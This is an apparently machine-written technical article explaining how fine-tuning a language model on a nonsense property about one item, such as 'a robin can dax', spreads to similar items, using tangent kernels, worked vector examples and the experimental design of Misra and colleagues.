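# How fine-tuning a property on one item generalises to similar items in pre-trained neural networks

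## What does it mean for a network to extend a property from one item to another?

Property induction means extending a property from one or more items to others when logic does not require it. Someone who learns that robins have a certain bone will usually expect sparrows to have it too. Similarly, when researchers train a neural network on a new fact about one item, its answers about other items also change.

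In *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested how language models extend a property from one item to another. They took models that could already classify simple sentences as true or false, and trained them on a sentence containing a nonsense word, such as "a robin can dax", until the models classified it as true. The researchers then froze the models and recorded the probability they gave to the same claim about other animals.

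Suppose someone asks such a model about sparrows, salmon and chairs. The training sentence mentioned none of them, and daxing is made up, so no fact about the world settles the answers. The model still returns a probability for each, and training on the robin may have shifted all three. Misra and colleagues found higher probabilities for animals in the same category as the trained one than for animals outside it, so the sparrow should get a higher probability than the salmon. If the chair's probability rises as much as the sparrow's, the model has probably learned only to label any sentence containing "dax" as true.

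### What fine-tuning changes

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a number, its weight, and the weights largely determine what output the network produces for a given input. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training as the first stage and the one that takes the most computing power: the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Language models do this by predicting words. Most current ones predict the next word, while the older models that Misra and colleagues used (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) filled in blanked-out words. By the end of pre-training, the weights reflect a good deal about robins, since the words around "robin" in ordinary text resemble those around "sparrow" far more than those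 around "chair".

Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a specific and usually much smaller set of examples. The standard method is gradient descent. For the robin it goes as follows. The model receives "a robin can dax" and returns a probability *p* that the sentence is true. A loss function turns the error into a number, here −log *p*, which is 0.92 when *p* is 0.4 and only 0.05 when *p* is 0.95. Calculus then gives the gradient, which states for every weight how much the loss would change if that weight rose very slightly. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

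new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient of the loss for that weight

The learning rate is a small constant that sets the size of each step. The procedure repeats until the model classifies the sentence correctly. The loss is computed only on the robin sentence, so any change in the model's answer about sparrows is a by-product of adjustments made to fit the robin sentence.

Fine-tuning updates the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the picture of it as a thin layer over an unchanged core. Some methods that use less compute seem to be exceptions, because they freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. But the additional weights act on the same internal computations, and developers can fold them into the original ones afterwards. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues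 (2026) did this after each new fact in the main experiments of *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*.

A model can also get information from its prompt. A user could write "robins can dax" and ask about sparrows in the next line, without changing the weights. Researchers call this kind of information "in context" and information from training "in weights". In the robin test, the taught sentence isn't in the prompt when the model is asked about sparrows, so it can only affect the answer through the weights.

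### Hidden representations and their similarity

The layers between input and output hold intermediate results. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied nearly the simplest network with such a layer. An input vector **x** (a list of numbers) identifies an item, such as a canary. One set of weights turns **x** into a second vector, **h** = W¹**x**, and another turns **h** into predictions about the item's properties, **ŷ** = W²**h**. The middle layer is called "hidden" because it is neither input nor output, and **h** is the canary's hidden representation. The readout for one property, such as "can fly", is the set of weights in W² that lead to that property. To predict the property, the network multiplies each number in **h** by the matching weight and adds up the results.

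Large language models have many more layers, with more complicated steps between them. Each word or piece of a word has a vector at every layer, so researchers have to choose which vectors to examine. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) used the vector at the last piece of an item's name, from layer 8 of 12 in one model and layer 8 of 16 in another, because earlier work had found more information about meaning in the intermediate layers than at either end.

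Two hidden representations are similar when their vectors lie close together. Researchers commonly measure this closeness in two ways. The vectors below are invented and have three numbers each, while those in a real model would have hundreds or thousands.

| Item | Hidden representation | Dot product with robin | Cosine with robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (2, 2, 1) | 9 | 1.00 |
| Sparrow | (2, 1, 2) | 8 | 0.89 |
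| Salmon | (2, −1, 2) | 4 | 0.44 |
| Chair | (−2, 1, 2) | 0 | 0.00 |

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which for robin and sparrow gives 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 8. The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. Every vector in the table has length 3 (the square root of 4 + 4 + 1), so the cosine for robin and sparrow is 8/9, or 0.89. Cosines range from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point the same way.

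The two measures can rank items differently. If the salmon's vector were twice as long, (4, −2, 4), its dot product with the robin would rise to 8 and tie with the sparrow's, while its cosine would stay at 0.44. In the network that Saxe and colleagues analysed, a new property reaches other items in proportion to their dot product with the trained item, so vector length affects how strongly the property generalises. Misra and colleagues used the cosine, which does not depend on length, to look for animals outside a category that resembled the trained ones.

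### Why the property is made up

In the running example, the robin is the premise item, the one researchers use to teach the model the property. Sparrows, salmon and chairs are target items, which are not used to teach it. The spread is how much training on the premise item changes the model's answers about target items. The term "premise" comes from psychology. *Category-based induction* (Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, 1990) examined arguments such as "Grizzly bears love onions. Therefore, all bears love onions", and called an argument strong to the extent that believing the premise leads people to believe the conclusion.

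"Can dax" is a novel property, or what psychologists call a "blank property", meaning a made-up one about which the model or person has no prior knowledge. Blok, Medin and Osherson, in *Induction as conditional probability judgment*, note that most research on category-based induction has used such properties, which psychologists design to call up as little existing knowledge as possible. If the property is real, existing knowledge can explain the result. A model that has just learned "robins can fly" will also affirm that sparrows can fly, but it would have done so before the training, so its answer doesn't show what the training did.

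Even an invented phrase has some associations before fine-tuning. "Can dax" has the grammar of an ability, so it suits a sparrow better than a chair. Misra and colleagues varied the form, with eight properties that included "has feps", "is a wug" and "is vorpal", but "vorpal" comes from Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which the pre-training text may well have contained. Defining the spread as a change removes much of the problem, because any association the model already had between "vorpal" and chairs is part of the starting point.

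Sobotka and colleagues invented the items as well as the properties. They gave their models sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely", then measured whether the property extended to "ruper", an item that shared other properties with bisder. Inventing the items let them control every pairing of item and property. This isn't possible with real animals, because nobody can fully account for which animals and properties appeared together in the pre-training text. However, the model has no prior information about ruper, so it has to learn ruper's category during the experiment. Real animals such as robins and sparrows are therefore a better test of what a model has stored from ordinary pre-training.

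### Paraphrase, entailment and test accuracy

A model that has learned "a robin can dax" should also accept "robins are able to dax". This is paraphrase recognition, since both sentences make the same claim about the same item. A model that rejects the second sentence has not learned the fact properly.

Entailment goes beyond rewording a fact, but only to what the fact guarantees. If robins can dax, then at least one kind of bird can dax. If all birds can dax, then robins can, which is property inheritance, the extension of a property from a category to its members. Whether sparrows can dax does not follow from the robin sentence or from anything else the model has learned. Misra (2021), in *On Semantic Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models*, contrasts logical tests of language models, which have right or wrong answers, with the extension of a property taught on one bird,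 which may be strong for canaries, weak for giraffes, and different from one bird to another.

Extending a property to another item is different from working out what a fact implies about the item it describes. The questions that O'Neill and colleagues wrote for their invented facts are of the second kind. One fact was that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The paraphrase question was what happens to zorvathine below that temperature. The application question was how to make solid zorvathine liquid, and the composition question was whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. (It would not, because liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C.) The model can answer all three by combining the fact about zorvathine with ordinary knowledge. A question about property induction would be whether some other metal melts on cooling, which the fact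 does not determine.

Models sometimes fail even the settled questions. O'Neill and colleagues graded each answer strictly, for the conclusion the question asked for, and leniently, for any answer that contained the relevant fact. After training on one statement repeated many times, lenient accuracy exceeded strict accuracy by 26 to 28 percentage points, so the models could often state the fact without drawing the conclusion. With 24 varied restatements and examples, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. If a newly trained model does not extend daxing from robins to sparrows, one possible reason is that it learned the robin sentence as little more than a string of words. A test of spread therefore needs a separate check that the model has learned the taught fact itself.

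Ordinary test accuracy differs from extending a property from one item to another, and the study by Misra and colleagues measured both. Before introducing any nonsense words, they fine-tuned their models on thousands of sentences about real properties, such as "a cat has fur" (true) and "a table has fur" (false). They then tested the models on properties absent from that training set. The models reached F1 scores, a standard measure of classification accuracy, of 0.78 to 0.79, where chance would give 0.66. Such scores are possible because the test sentences have known answers and the models can learn the task from many training examples.

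The robin trial starts from one sentence, or at most five premise items, and has no single correct answer. A model could limit daxing to robins or extend it to every bird without making an error. Researchers can only compare the model's pattern of extension with an outside standard, such as human judgements or a system of categories. When Sobotka and colleagues call an extension "correct", they mean that it follows the category tree they built into the training data.

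### What a model will infer from its training data

Sobotka and colleagues argue that studying this is practically useful because a fact about one thing influences a model's predictions about others, so anyone who wants to anticipate what a model will infer from its data, or over-generalise, has to know how far facts spread. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on short invented texts, one of which linked the feeling of joy to the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model brought up vermilion when it described human skin, sand and polluted water. The effect was much weaker for prompts on unrelated themes, such as countries or jobs. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) had earlier reported a similar leak, in which a model fine-tuned on the false statement that mammals arrived 79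 million years ago also gave "79" for their running speed. In both cases a word leaked into answers to other questions of the same type, which is a looser kind of spread than a property passing from robins to sparrows, and plainly a mistake. Generalising from robins to sparrows is harder to judge. Similarly, if a company fine-tunes a customer-service model on a defect in one product, the model may then report the defect in a similar product from the same range. Whether that is a sensible inference or a false alarm depends on whether the two products share the faulty part.

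## Why does changing one association change the answers for similar items?

A network uses some of the same weights to compute its answers about robins and sparrows, so training it on the robin sentence can also change its answer to whether sparrows can dax. The size of the change depends on how much the two computations have in common. For the simplest networks, a few lines of algebra give the exact size. For large models, the same algebra gives an approximation that works well for some kinds of fine-tuning and badly for others.

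### When only the readout changes

Suppose a network already has hidden representations for robins, sparrows, salmon and chairs, and researchers add one new output, "can dax". Training changes only the readout weights for this output, **w**. The network's answer for item *j* is the dot product **w**·**h**ⱼ, where **h**ⱼ is the item's hidden representation. Because **w** starts at zero, every answer starts at 0. Training on the robin, item *i*, has to raise its answer to 1.

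Many readouts would do this. The smallest of them points in the same direction as **h**ᵢ, because any part of **w** at right angles to **h**ᵢ would make **w** longer without affecting the robin's answer. So **w** is some number *c* times **h**ᵢ. The requirement **w**·**h**ᵢ = 1 then gives *c* = 1/‖**h**ᵢ‖², where ‖**h**ᵢ‖ is the length of the robin's vector:

**w** = **h**ᵢ / ‖**h**ᵢ‖²

Gradient descent on the squared error arrives at the same readout. Each step adds a multiple of **h**ᵢ to **w**, so a readout that starts at zero can only grow along **h**ᵢ, and it stops growing when the robin's answer reaches 1. The answer for any other item follows directly:

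answer for *j* = (**h**ⱼ·**h**ᵢ) / ‖**h**ᵢ‖²

Saxe and colleagues give this formula for their linear network. They let only the new readout change so that learning the new fact does not disrupt what the network has already learned about the items and their other properties.

The vectors below are also invented, but this time their lengths differ. The robin's squared length is 3² + 4² = 25, so its readout is (0.12, 0.16, 0).

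| Item | Hidden representation | Dot product with robin | Cosine with robin | Distance from robin | Answer after training on robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (3, 4, 0) | 25 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sparrow | (3, 3, 1) | 21 | 0.96 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| Salmon | (3, 0, 4) | 9 | 0.36 | 5.7 | 0.36 |
| Chair | (0, −1, 5) | −4 | −0.16 | 7.7 | −0.16 |
| Crow | (6, 8, 0) | 50 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 2.00 |

The first four rows follow the expected order, and the chair even moves slightly away from the property. The crow shows that neither cosine nor distance is the rule. Its vector points in exactly the same direction as the robin's, so its cosine is 1, but it is twice as long and its answer is 2.0, twice that of the robin, on which the network learned the property. The crow is also much farther from the robin than the sparrow is, yet it gets a higher answer. Saxe and colleagues describe the new property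 as spreading to items whose representations are close to the trained one, which is a fair summary when all the vectors have about the same length.

The rule is also not symmetric. If the network learns the property on the sparrow instead, the divisor is the sparrow's squared length, 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, and the robin's answer is 21/19, or 1.11. This is higher than the sparrow's answer after training on the robin, although the cosine between their vectors is the same in both cases. In general, a new property generalises more strongly to items with long vectors and less strongly from them.

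Saxe and colleagues also treat the opposite case, in which a new item has a familiar property. To teach the network that "a blick can move", they train only the weights from the blick to the hidden layer and keep all the readouts fixed. By the same algebra, the blick's vector comes to lie along the readout for "can move". Whether the network then predicts that the blick has wings depends on the dot product between the readouts for "can move" and "has wings", divided by the squared length of the "can move" readout. The network therefore also gives the blick the properties that go with being able to move among familiar items. This case is closer to what Sobotka and colleagues did with invented items such as "ruper".

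Earlier learning determines which items a network represents as similar. Saxe and colleagues' network represents canaries as more like salmon than oaks because canaries and salmon share properties such as "can move". Hidden representations separate gradually over training, so a new fact taught early in training would spread more widely than the same fact taught later.

### When all the weights change

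Ordinary fine-tuning has no rule that protects the lower layers. To find the effect of one training step in a network where every weight can move, write *f*(x) for the score that the network gives to input x. The output gradient ∇*f*(x) is like the gradient of the loss, except that it gives each weight's effect on the score. A gradient descent step on x changes the weights by

change in weights = −η × *L*′ × ∇*f*(x)

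where η is the learning rate and *L*′ is the rate at which the loss changes with the score. *L*′ is negative when the score is too low. For a small step, the score of another input x′ changes by roughly the dot product of its own output gradient with the change in the weights. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

change in *f*(x′) ≈ −η × *L*′ × *K*(x′, x), with *K*(x′, x) = ∇*f*(x′)·∇*f*(x)

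*K* is the tangent kernel. It is large and positive when the weight changes that raise the robin's score would also raise the sparrow's, zero when the two scores depend on different weights or the shared effects cancel out, and negative when raising one score lowers the other. The derivation doesn't depend on the property being made up, so the kernel is also relevant to edits to real facts. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in 2018 for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights, but any network has one at any setting of its weights, as Malladi, Wettig and colleagues note in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023).

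In the special case of the readout-only network, an item's output gradient is its hidden representation, so *K* is the dot product **h**ⱼ·**h**ᵢ. Dividing the change for item *j* by the change for the trained item gives *K*(x′, x)/*K*(x, x), the formula that produced 0.84 for the sparrow.

With one linear hidden layer, where **h** = *W*x and the score is **w**·**h**, both sets of weights contribute:

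*K*(x′, x) = **h**(x′)·**h**(x) + ‖**w**‖² × (x′·x)

The first term comes from the readout and the second from the layer below it. The second term contains the squared length of the readout **w** as a factor, so if **w** starts at zero, this term is zero at the first step and the change spreads only according to similarity between hidden representations. As **w** grows, the lower layer also starts to change, and its contribution depends on similarity between the raw inputs.

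The effect of changing the lower layer depends on the inputs. In the network of Saxe and colleagues, each item has its own input, so x′·x is 0 for any two different items and 1 for an item with itself. Changes to the lower layer then affect only the robin. They lengthen its hidden vector, so the readout doesn't have to grow as much. With the vectors in the table, this makes almost no difference, and the sparrow still ends at 0.84 if both layers train in very small steps. If every vector were a tenth as long, the robin's vector would more than double in length during training and the sparrow would end at only 0.39, even though the cosines are the same. A network can therefore fit a new fact partly by changing its representation of that one item, and the more it does this, the less the fact spreads to similar items.

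Sentences behave differently because they share words. "A robin can dax" and "a chair can dax" differ in only one word, so changes in the lower layers can raise both sentences' scores, regardless of how similar the hidden representations of robins and chairs are. In Misra and colleagues' models, the weights of the true-or-false readout didn't start at zero, so the lower layers could contribute from the first training step.

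### From scores to probabilities

Language models turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Raising one answer must then lower the others. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break the effect of a training step into three factors to allow for this:

change in log probabilities for x′ ≈ −η × *A*(x′) × *K*(x′, x) × *G*(x, y)

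Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the factors normalisation (*A*), similarity (*K*) and prediction gap (*G*). *A* depends on the model's current probabilities for the target x′ and keeps their total at 1. *K* is the tangent kernel again, now a matrix with one entry for each pair of possible answers. *G* is the difference between the model's current probabilities for the training input x and the correct answer y. The formula leaves out an error that grows with the square of the learning rate. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests, but only for the first token (word or piece of a word) of a response, because the effects are harder to track across a whole sequence.

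With two answers, "true" and "false", and only the readout training, the three factors reduce to a short expression. If *p* is the current probability of "true" for the robin sentence and *q* that for the target sentence, then

change in log *q* ≈ 2η × (**h**′·**h**) × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

The table works this out with the earlier dot products and a learning rate of 0.01.

| Target | Dot product with robin | *p* (robin) | *q* (target) | Change in log *q* |
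|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 21 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.151 |
| Salmon | 9 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.065 |
| Sparrow, if the model already leans towards "true" | 21 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.025 |
| Sparrow, when the model has nearly learned the robin sentence | 21 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.013 |

The third row matters most for anyone who runs such a test, because a small change in log probability can mean either low similarity or a probability that was already high. For example, a sparrow sentence with a probability of 0.9 changes less than a salmon sentence at 0.4, even though the sparrow is much more similar to the robin. The last row shows the steps getting smaller as the model learns the taught sentence.

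### Local elasticity

The tangent kernel makes a prediction that researchers can check directly in trained networks. They take one training step on one input and measure how much the outputs for others move. He and Su (2019) did this in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*. They called a classifier locally elastic if a step on x changes its prediction for x′ a lot when the two inputs are similar and only a little when they are not, with a gradual decline in between. Their main measure was a ratio:

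relative change = |change in prediction for x′| / |change in prediction for x|

He and Su first used artificial data, where they could define similarity exactly. In one test, the points of each class lay on a wavy loop in three dimensions, and similarity was measured by distance along the loop. For a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, the correlation between distance and relative change was −0.97. For a linear network of the same size, it was −0.48. On a second shape, made of folded boxes, the correlations were −0.92 for the ReLU network and −0.14 for the linear one.

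It may seem odd that the linear networks did so badly, since the network of Saxe and colleagues is also linear and spreads properties strictly by similarity. The explanation is in the type of similarity. He and Su show that for a linear network with a bias (a constant that the network adds before it gives its answer) the ratio, before taking absolute values, is

(x·x′ + 1) / (‖x‖² + 1)

These are dot products of the raw inputs, which do not fall steadily with distance around a loop. For the point (8, 0, 1), the ratio is 2/66, or 0.03, at the point a quarter of the way round, (0, 8, 1), and −62/66, or −0.94, at the point on the far side, (−8, 0, 1). A step on the first point therefore hardly changes the answer for the second, but changes the answer for the most distant point almost as much as for the first, in the opposite direction. The absolute value hides this change of sign. Saxe and colleagues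 keep the sign, and their dot products compare learned hidden representations rather than raw inputs.

He and Su's formula for a two-layer ReLU network has an extra factor, the fraction of the units active for x that are also active for x′. Distant points share fewer active units, so this factor is smaller for them. With random weights, the two points on opposite sides of the loop would share about one active unit in nine, reducing the relative change from 0.94 to about 0.1.

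He and Su also tested ResNet-152, a large image classifier pre-trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They updated the network on 50 pictures of tabby cats, one at a time, and measured the effect on its predictions for 25 tiger cats and 25 warplanes. The changes were larger for the tiger cats (rank test, p = 0.0007). In one example, the prediction changed by 0.03 for a tiger cat and 0.002 for a warplane, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. That warplane was closer than the tiger cat to the tabby cat in raw pixel values, so the effect depended on similarity in what the network had learned about the pictures.

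This evidence is weakened by the averages in the same paper, where the relative change was larger for warplanes (6.6) than for tiger cats (4.4). A few very large changes among the warplanes could have raised their average without affecting a test based on ranks, but He and Su do not say whether that happened.

He and Su also used the way changes spread between images to find which images were similar. They trained networks to tell one group of handwritten digits, such as 5s and 9s, from a group of other digits, without ever giving the networks separate labels for 5 and 9. They recorded how a training step on each image changed the predictions for the rest, then sorted the images into two clusters by these changes. The clusters matched the true digits 89.3% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a standard clustering method applied to the images themselves and 50% for chance. When the networks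 started from random weights instead of nearly trained ones, accuracy fell to 59.0%, so the similarity that guides the spread comes largely from earlier training.

However, the method's success depended on the choice of contrasting digits. It separated 5s from 8s 75.9% of the time when the contrasting digits were 3 and 9, but only 53.7% with 6 and 9. On the colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection, no version got above 63%.

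In *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) studied when the effect appears. They trained a smaller image network, ResNet-18, on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-10, and tracked throughout training how a step on one image affected predictions for others. He and Su's original ratio did not separate the classes, so the team replaced the change in output with the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities and averaged over 20 images from each class. By this measure, a step on a picture of a plane affected predictions for other planes more than those for cars or ships. Influence within a class stayed roughly constant during training, while influence between classes declined because the network learned to keep classes apart.

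When Dan and colleagues trained networks to predict a number instead of a class, they saw almost the reverse of the classification result. The relative change rose quickly while the error was falling fastest and then stayed high, so late steps affected distant inputs more than early steps did. Local elasticity is therefore a tendency that depends on the task, the measure and the stage of training. The classification result is more relevant to property induction, where the models judge sentences as true or false, but neither study used language.

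### Terms that all items share

A bias raises the answer for every item. It is a single weight that the network adds to the score whatever the input, so its entry in every output gradient is 1 and it adds 1 to the kernel for every pair of items. If the "can dax" output has a trainable bias that starts at zero, the answer for item *j* becomes (**h**ⱼ·**h**ᵢ + 1)/(‖**h**ᵢ‖² + 1). How much this matters depends on the length of the vectors:

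| Item | No bias | With bias | With bias, all vectors a fifth as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sparrow | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Salmon | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Chair | −0.16 | −0.12 | 0.42 |

The items rank in the same order in all three columns, but in the last one the chair gets 0.42 of a property that it would otherwise lose slightly. Someone who tested only the sparrow would see 0.92 and might conclude that the network had generalised from robins to similar birds, when much of the effect came from a weight unrelated to birds.

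Several features of language models work like a bias. One is the word "dax", which occurs in every test sentence. Another is any component shared by the hidden representations of all inputs, because it adds the same amount to every dot product. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) measured how many independent directions carry most of the kernel in three language models, the largest of them LLaMA-3-8B. The effective number was between 1.5 and 5.2 at every token position and dataset size tested. At 1.5, a single direction accounts for two thirds of the total. The paper didn't examine what the dominant directions represent, but a large component shared by most inputs would produce this result and would make a new fact raise the answers for related and unrelated items alike.

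### Does fine-tuning behave like a fixed kernel?

The tangent kernel closely approximates the effect of one small training step, but fine-tuning on a new fact takes many steps. If the kernel stayed constant and the robin were the only premise item, every step would change the sparrow's score by the same fraction of the robin's change, *K*(x′, x)/*K*(x, x), so the total changes would have that ratio too. With several premise items, their similarity to one another would also matter. With a constant kernel, researchers could therefore predict how much the new fact would affect similar items from the pre-trained model alone.

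The kernel depends on the weights, which change during training. In a very wide network, each weight may barely move, and the kernel stays almost constant. But a network whose kernel never changed could not learn new similarities, and the *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) object that communication between inputs through a fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning". This is a strong objection to using a fixed kernel to explain pre-training, when a network acquires its representations. Fine-tuning is shorter and starts from representations that already work, so a fixed kernel is more plausible there. Ren tracked the kernel between pairs of handwritten digits during training and found that its overall size was relatively stable.

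Malladi and colleagues ran the most direct test on a language model. They said that fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour only if the change in the model's output was close to what the output gradients predicted (linearisation) and the gradients themselves stayed about the same (fixed features). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million weights, on 14 classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, mostly with 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 of the tasks, a calculation that used only the pre-trained model's kernel reached at least 90% of the accuracy of real fine-tuning. Eight of the tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour.

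Malladi and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand, and the thresholds were generous. They counted linearisation as holding if the linear approximation recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. They counted features as fixed if the average relative change in the kernel's entries was below 2, which allows entries to double.

How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended heavily on the wording of the task. In the successful cases, the input ended in a natural phrase with a blank, such as "It was ___", which RoBERTa filled with "great" or "terrible". It had learned this kind of task in pre-training. On one sentiment task with 16 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 89.0% and the kernel 88.3%. On a task that asked for the type of a question, where the prompt was only a colon, fine-tuning reached 80.3% and the kernel 56.0%. Malladi and colleagues explain that a model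 that can almost do the task already needs only small adjustments, which hardly change the kernel.

By that reasoning, a novel property is an intermediate case. Misra and colleagues' models had already been trained on the true-or-false format. But no model can be close to the right answer about daxing before it is taught that property, and training until the model is confident may move the weights quite far.

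The optimiser also affects how a change spreads to similar items. Most language-model fine-tuning uses Adam, which adapts each weight's step size to its recent gradients. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training Adam behaves much like a simpler method that moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The effect on another item *x*′ then depends on a different kernel, ∇*f*(*x*′)·sign(∇*f*(*x*)), which uses only the signs of the gradient for the premise item *x*.

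The sign-based method can reverse which of two items gets the larger answer. Take two items with hidden representations (5, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). After ordinary gradient descent on the robin, (3, 4, 0), their answers are 0.60 and 0.64. The sign-based method treats the robin's first two entries as equal, so the readout becomes (1/7, 1/7, 0) and the answers are 0.71 and 0.57. The hidden dot product with the robin no longer predicts which item gets the larger answer. Later in training, even the sign-based correction fails. Malladi and colleagues cite work by Littwin and Yang, which found that no kernel describes Adam in general when each step uses a large batch of examples.

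Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, turned the question round and asked how to make fine-tuning more linear. They added a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights. They proved that, for squared error and plain gradient descent, a suitable penalty limits the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, although the limit loosens as training goes on. Their experiments used RoBERTa-base with LoRA, one of the methods that train a small set of additional weights, together with a variant of Adam. On a sentiment task called SST-2 they found:

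| Strength of penalty | Distance moved by the weights | Gap from the linear model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |

The strongest penalties gave the smallest gaps, as the theory predicts, but somewhat reduced accuracy. The weights moved farthest with no penalty, yet the gap was smaller than with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. How far the weights move is therefore only a rough guide to how well the linear account works.

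The same caution applies to evidence from a larger, more recent model. Kowsher and Chen fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B and found that the mean drift of the weights stayed below 0.011 in every group of parameters. They take this to support a kernel account. For part of their analysis, they also treat fine-tuning as training a linear readout on fixed hidden states, which makes the kernel the dot product of hidden states, as in the simple network that gave the sparrow 0.84. But LLaMA-3-8B has about eight billion weights, and very small changes to that many weights can together change its gradients a lot. Kowsher and Chen call their analysis a design model, not an exact description of fine-tuning. A stricter test would compare the kernel before and after fine-tuning, as Malladi and colleagues did for a model about a sixtieth of the size.

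## How is the spread measured in a language model?

The tangent kernel predicts how far a new property should spread. Researchers measure the actual spread by teaching a model the property and then checking its answers about other items. Misra and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments in 2022 with a two-stage procedure. They used BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxl, which have between 206 and 355 million weights and are now mainly of historical interest, but the procedure works with any language model.

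### Stage one: learning to judge sentences

The first stage teaches the models to judge whether a sentence is true, which pre-training did not teach them to do. The sentences came from a collection in which 123 people had listed the properties of 638 things. Such lists have gaps because people often leave out the obvious. Participants listed "has a mouth" for only 6 of 152 animals, so treating unlisted properties as false could have taught the models that most animals have no mouth. Misra and colleagues corrected the data and ended up with 521 items and 3,735 properties, which formed 23,107 true item-property pairs.

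They then added an equal number of false sentences. For each property, they picked items that lacked it but closely resembled the items that had it, judging by their positions in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. A fact about zebras would get a false counterpart about horses rather than tables. This makes the task harder, and it repeatedly trains the models in stage one to deny a property to items similar to those that have it, which may reduce the spread in stage two.

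Four fifths of the 46,214 sentences were used for training, and the test sentences used only properties absent from training. A model might train on "has feathers" and be tested on "can fly". RoBERTa and ALBERT reached an F1 score of 0.79 and BERT reached 0.78, compared with 0.66 for chance. F1 combines precision (the share of "true" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true sentences that the model labels "true"). Chance is above 0.5 because a model that always answered "true" would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. The models clearly learned the task, but they still made many mistakes about real properties.

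### Stage two: one trial with the robin

In one trial, the researchers train the stage-one model on "a robin can dax" until it classifies the sentence as true. They then freeze the weights and have the model give a probability of "true" for "an albatross can dax", "an ostrich can dax" and so on. Finally, they reset the weights to their values at the end of stage one, so that this training can't affect later trials, such as one that teaches the model that cats have feps.

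The generalisation score summarises the answers for a group of target items:

G = (1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of target items, and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the model's probabilities of "true" for each one. A score of 0 means the model is certain that the property applies to every target, and lower scores mean less confidence. The probabilities below are invented.

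| Target | Probability of "true" | Log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| Canary | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Ostrich | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Zebra | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Bee | 0.55 | −0.60 |
| Salmon | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The three birds score (−0.22 − 0.29 − 0.51)/3 = −0.34 and the other animals score −0.60, so the property spreads more to birds in this model. Averaging logarithms gives extra weight to low probabilities. If the ostrich's probability were 0.10, both groups would have an average probability of 0.55, but the birds' score would fall to −0.94, well below that of the other animals. A low probability for one unusual bird can therefore hide the property's spread to the other birds.

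The formula leaves out the probabilities from before the training, so the generalisation score isn't a measure of spread in the strict sense.

### The main experiment

The main experiment used the 152 animals in the data. The premise items came from the six largest categories: 52 mammals, 36 birds, 18 insects, 14 fish, 8 molluscs and 7 reptiles. For each category, Misra and colleagues drew ten sets of each size from one to five premise items. In separate trials, they taught the model each of the eight made-up properties for each set. This gave 6 × 5 × 10 × 8 = 2,400 trials per model.

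In every trial, the remaining members of the category were the within-category targets. The team compared them with two equally large groups of animals from outside the category. One group was chosen at random, and the other contained the animals most similar to the premise items. Similarity was measured by the cosine between vectors in the model's embedding layer, which holds a vector for each word or piece of a word before the model takes context into account. If a property spread more within the category than to these similar outsiders, general similarity in how the words are used would be less likely to explain the spread.

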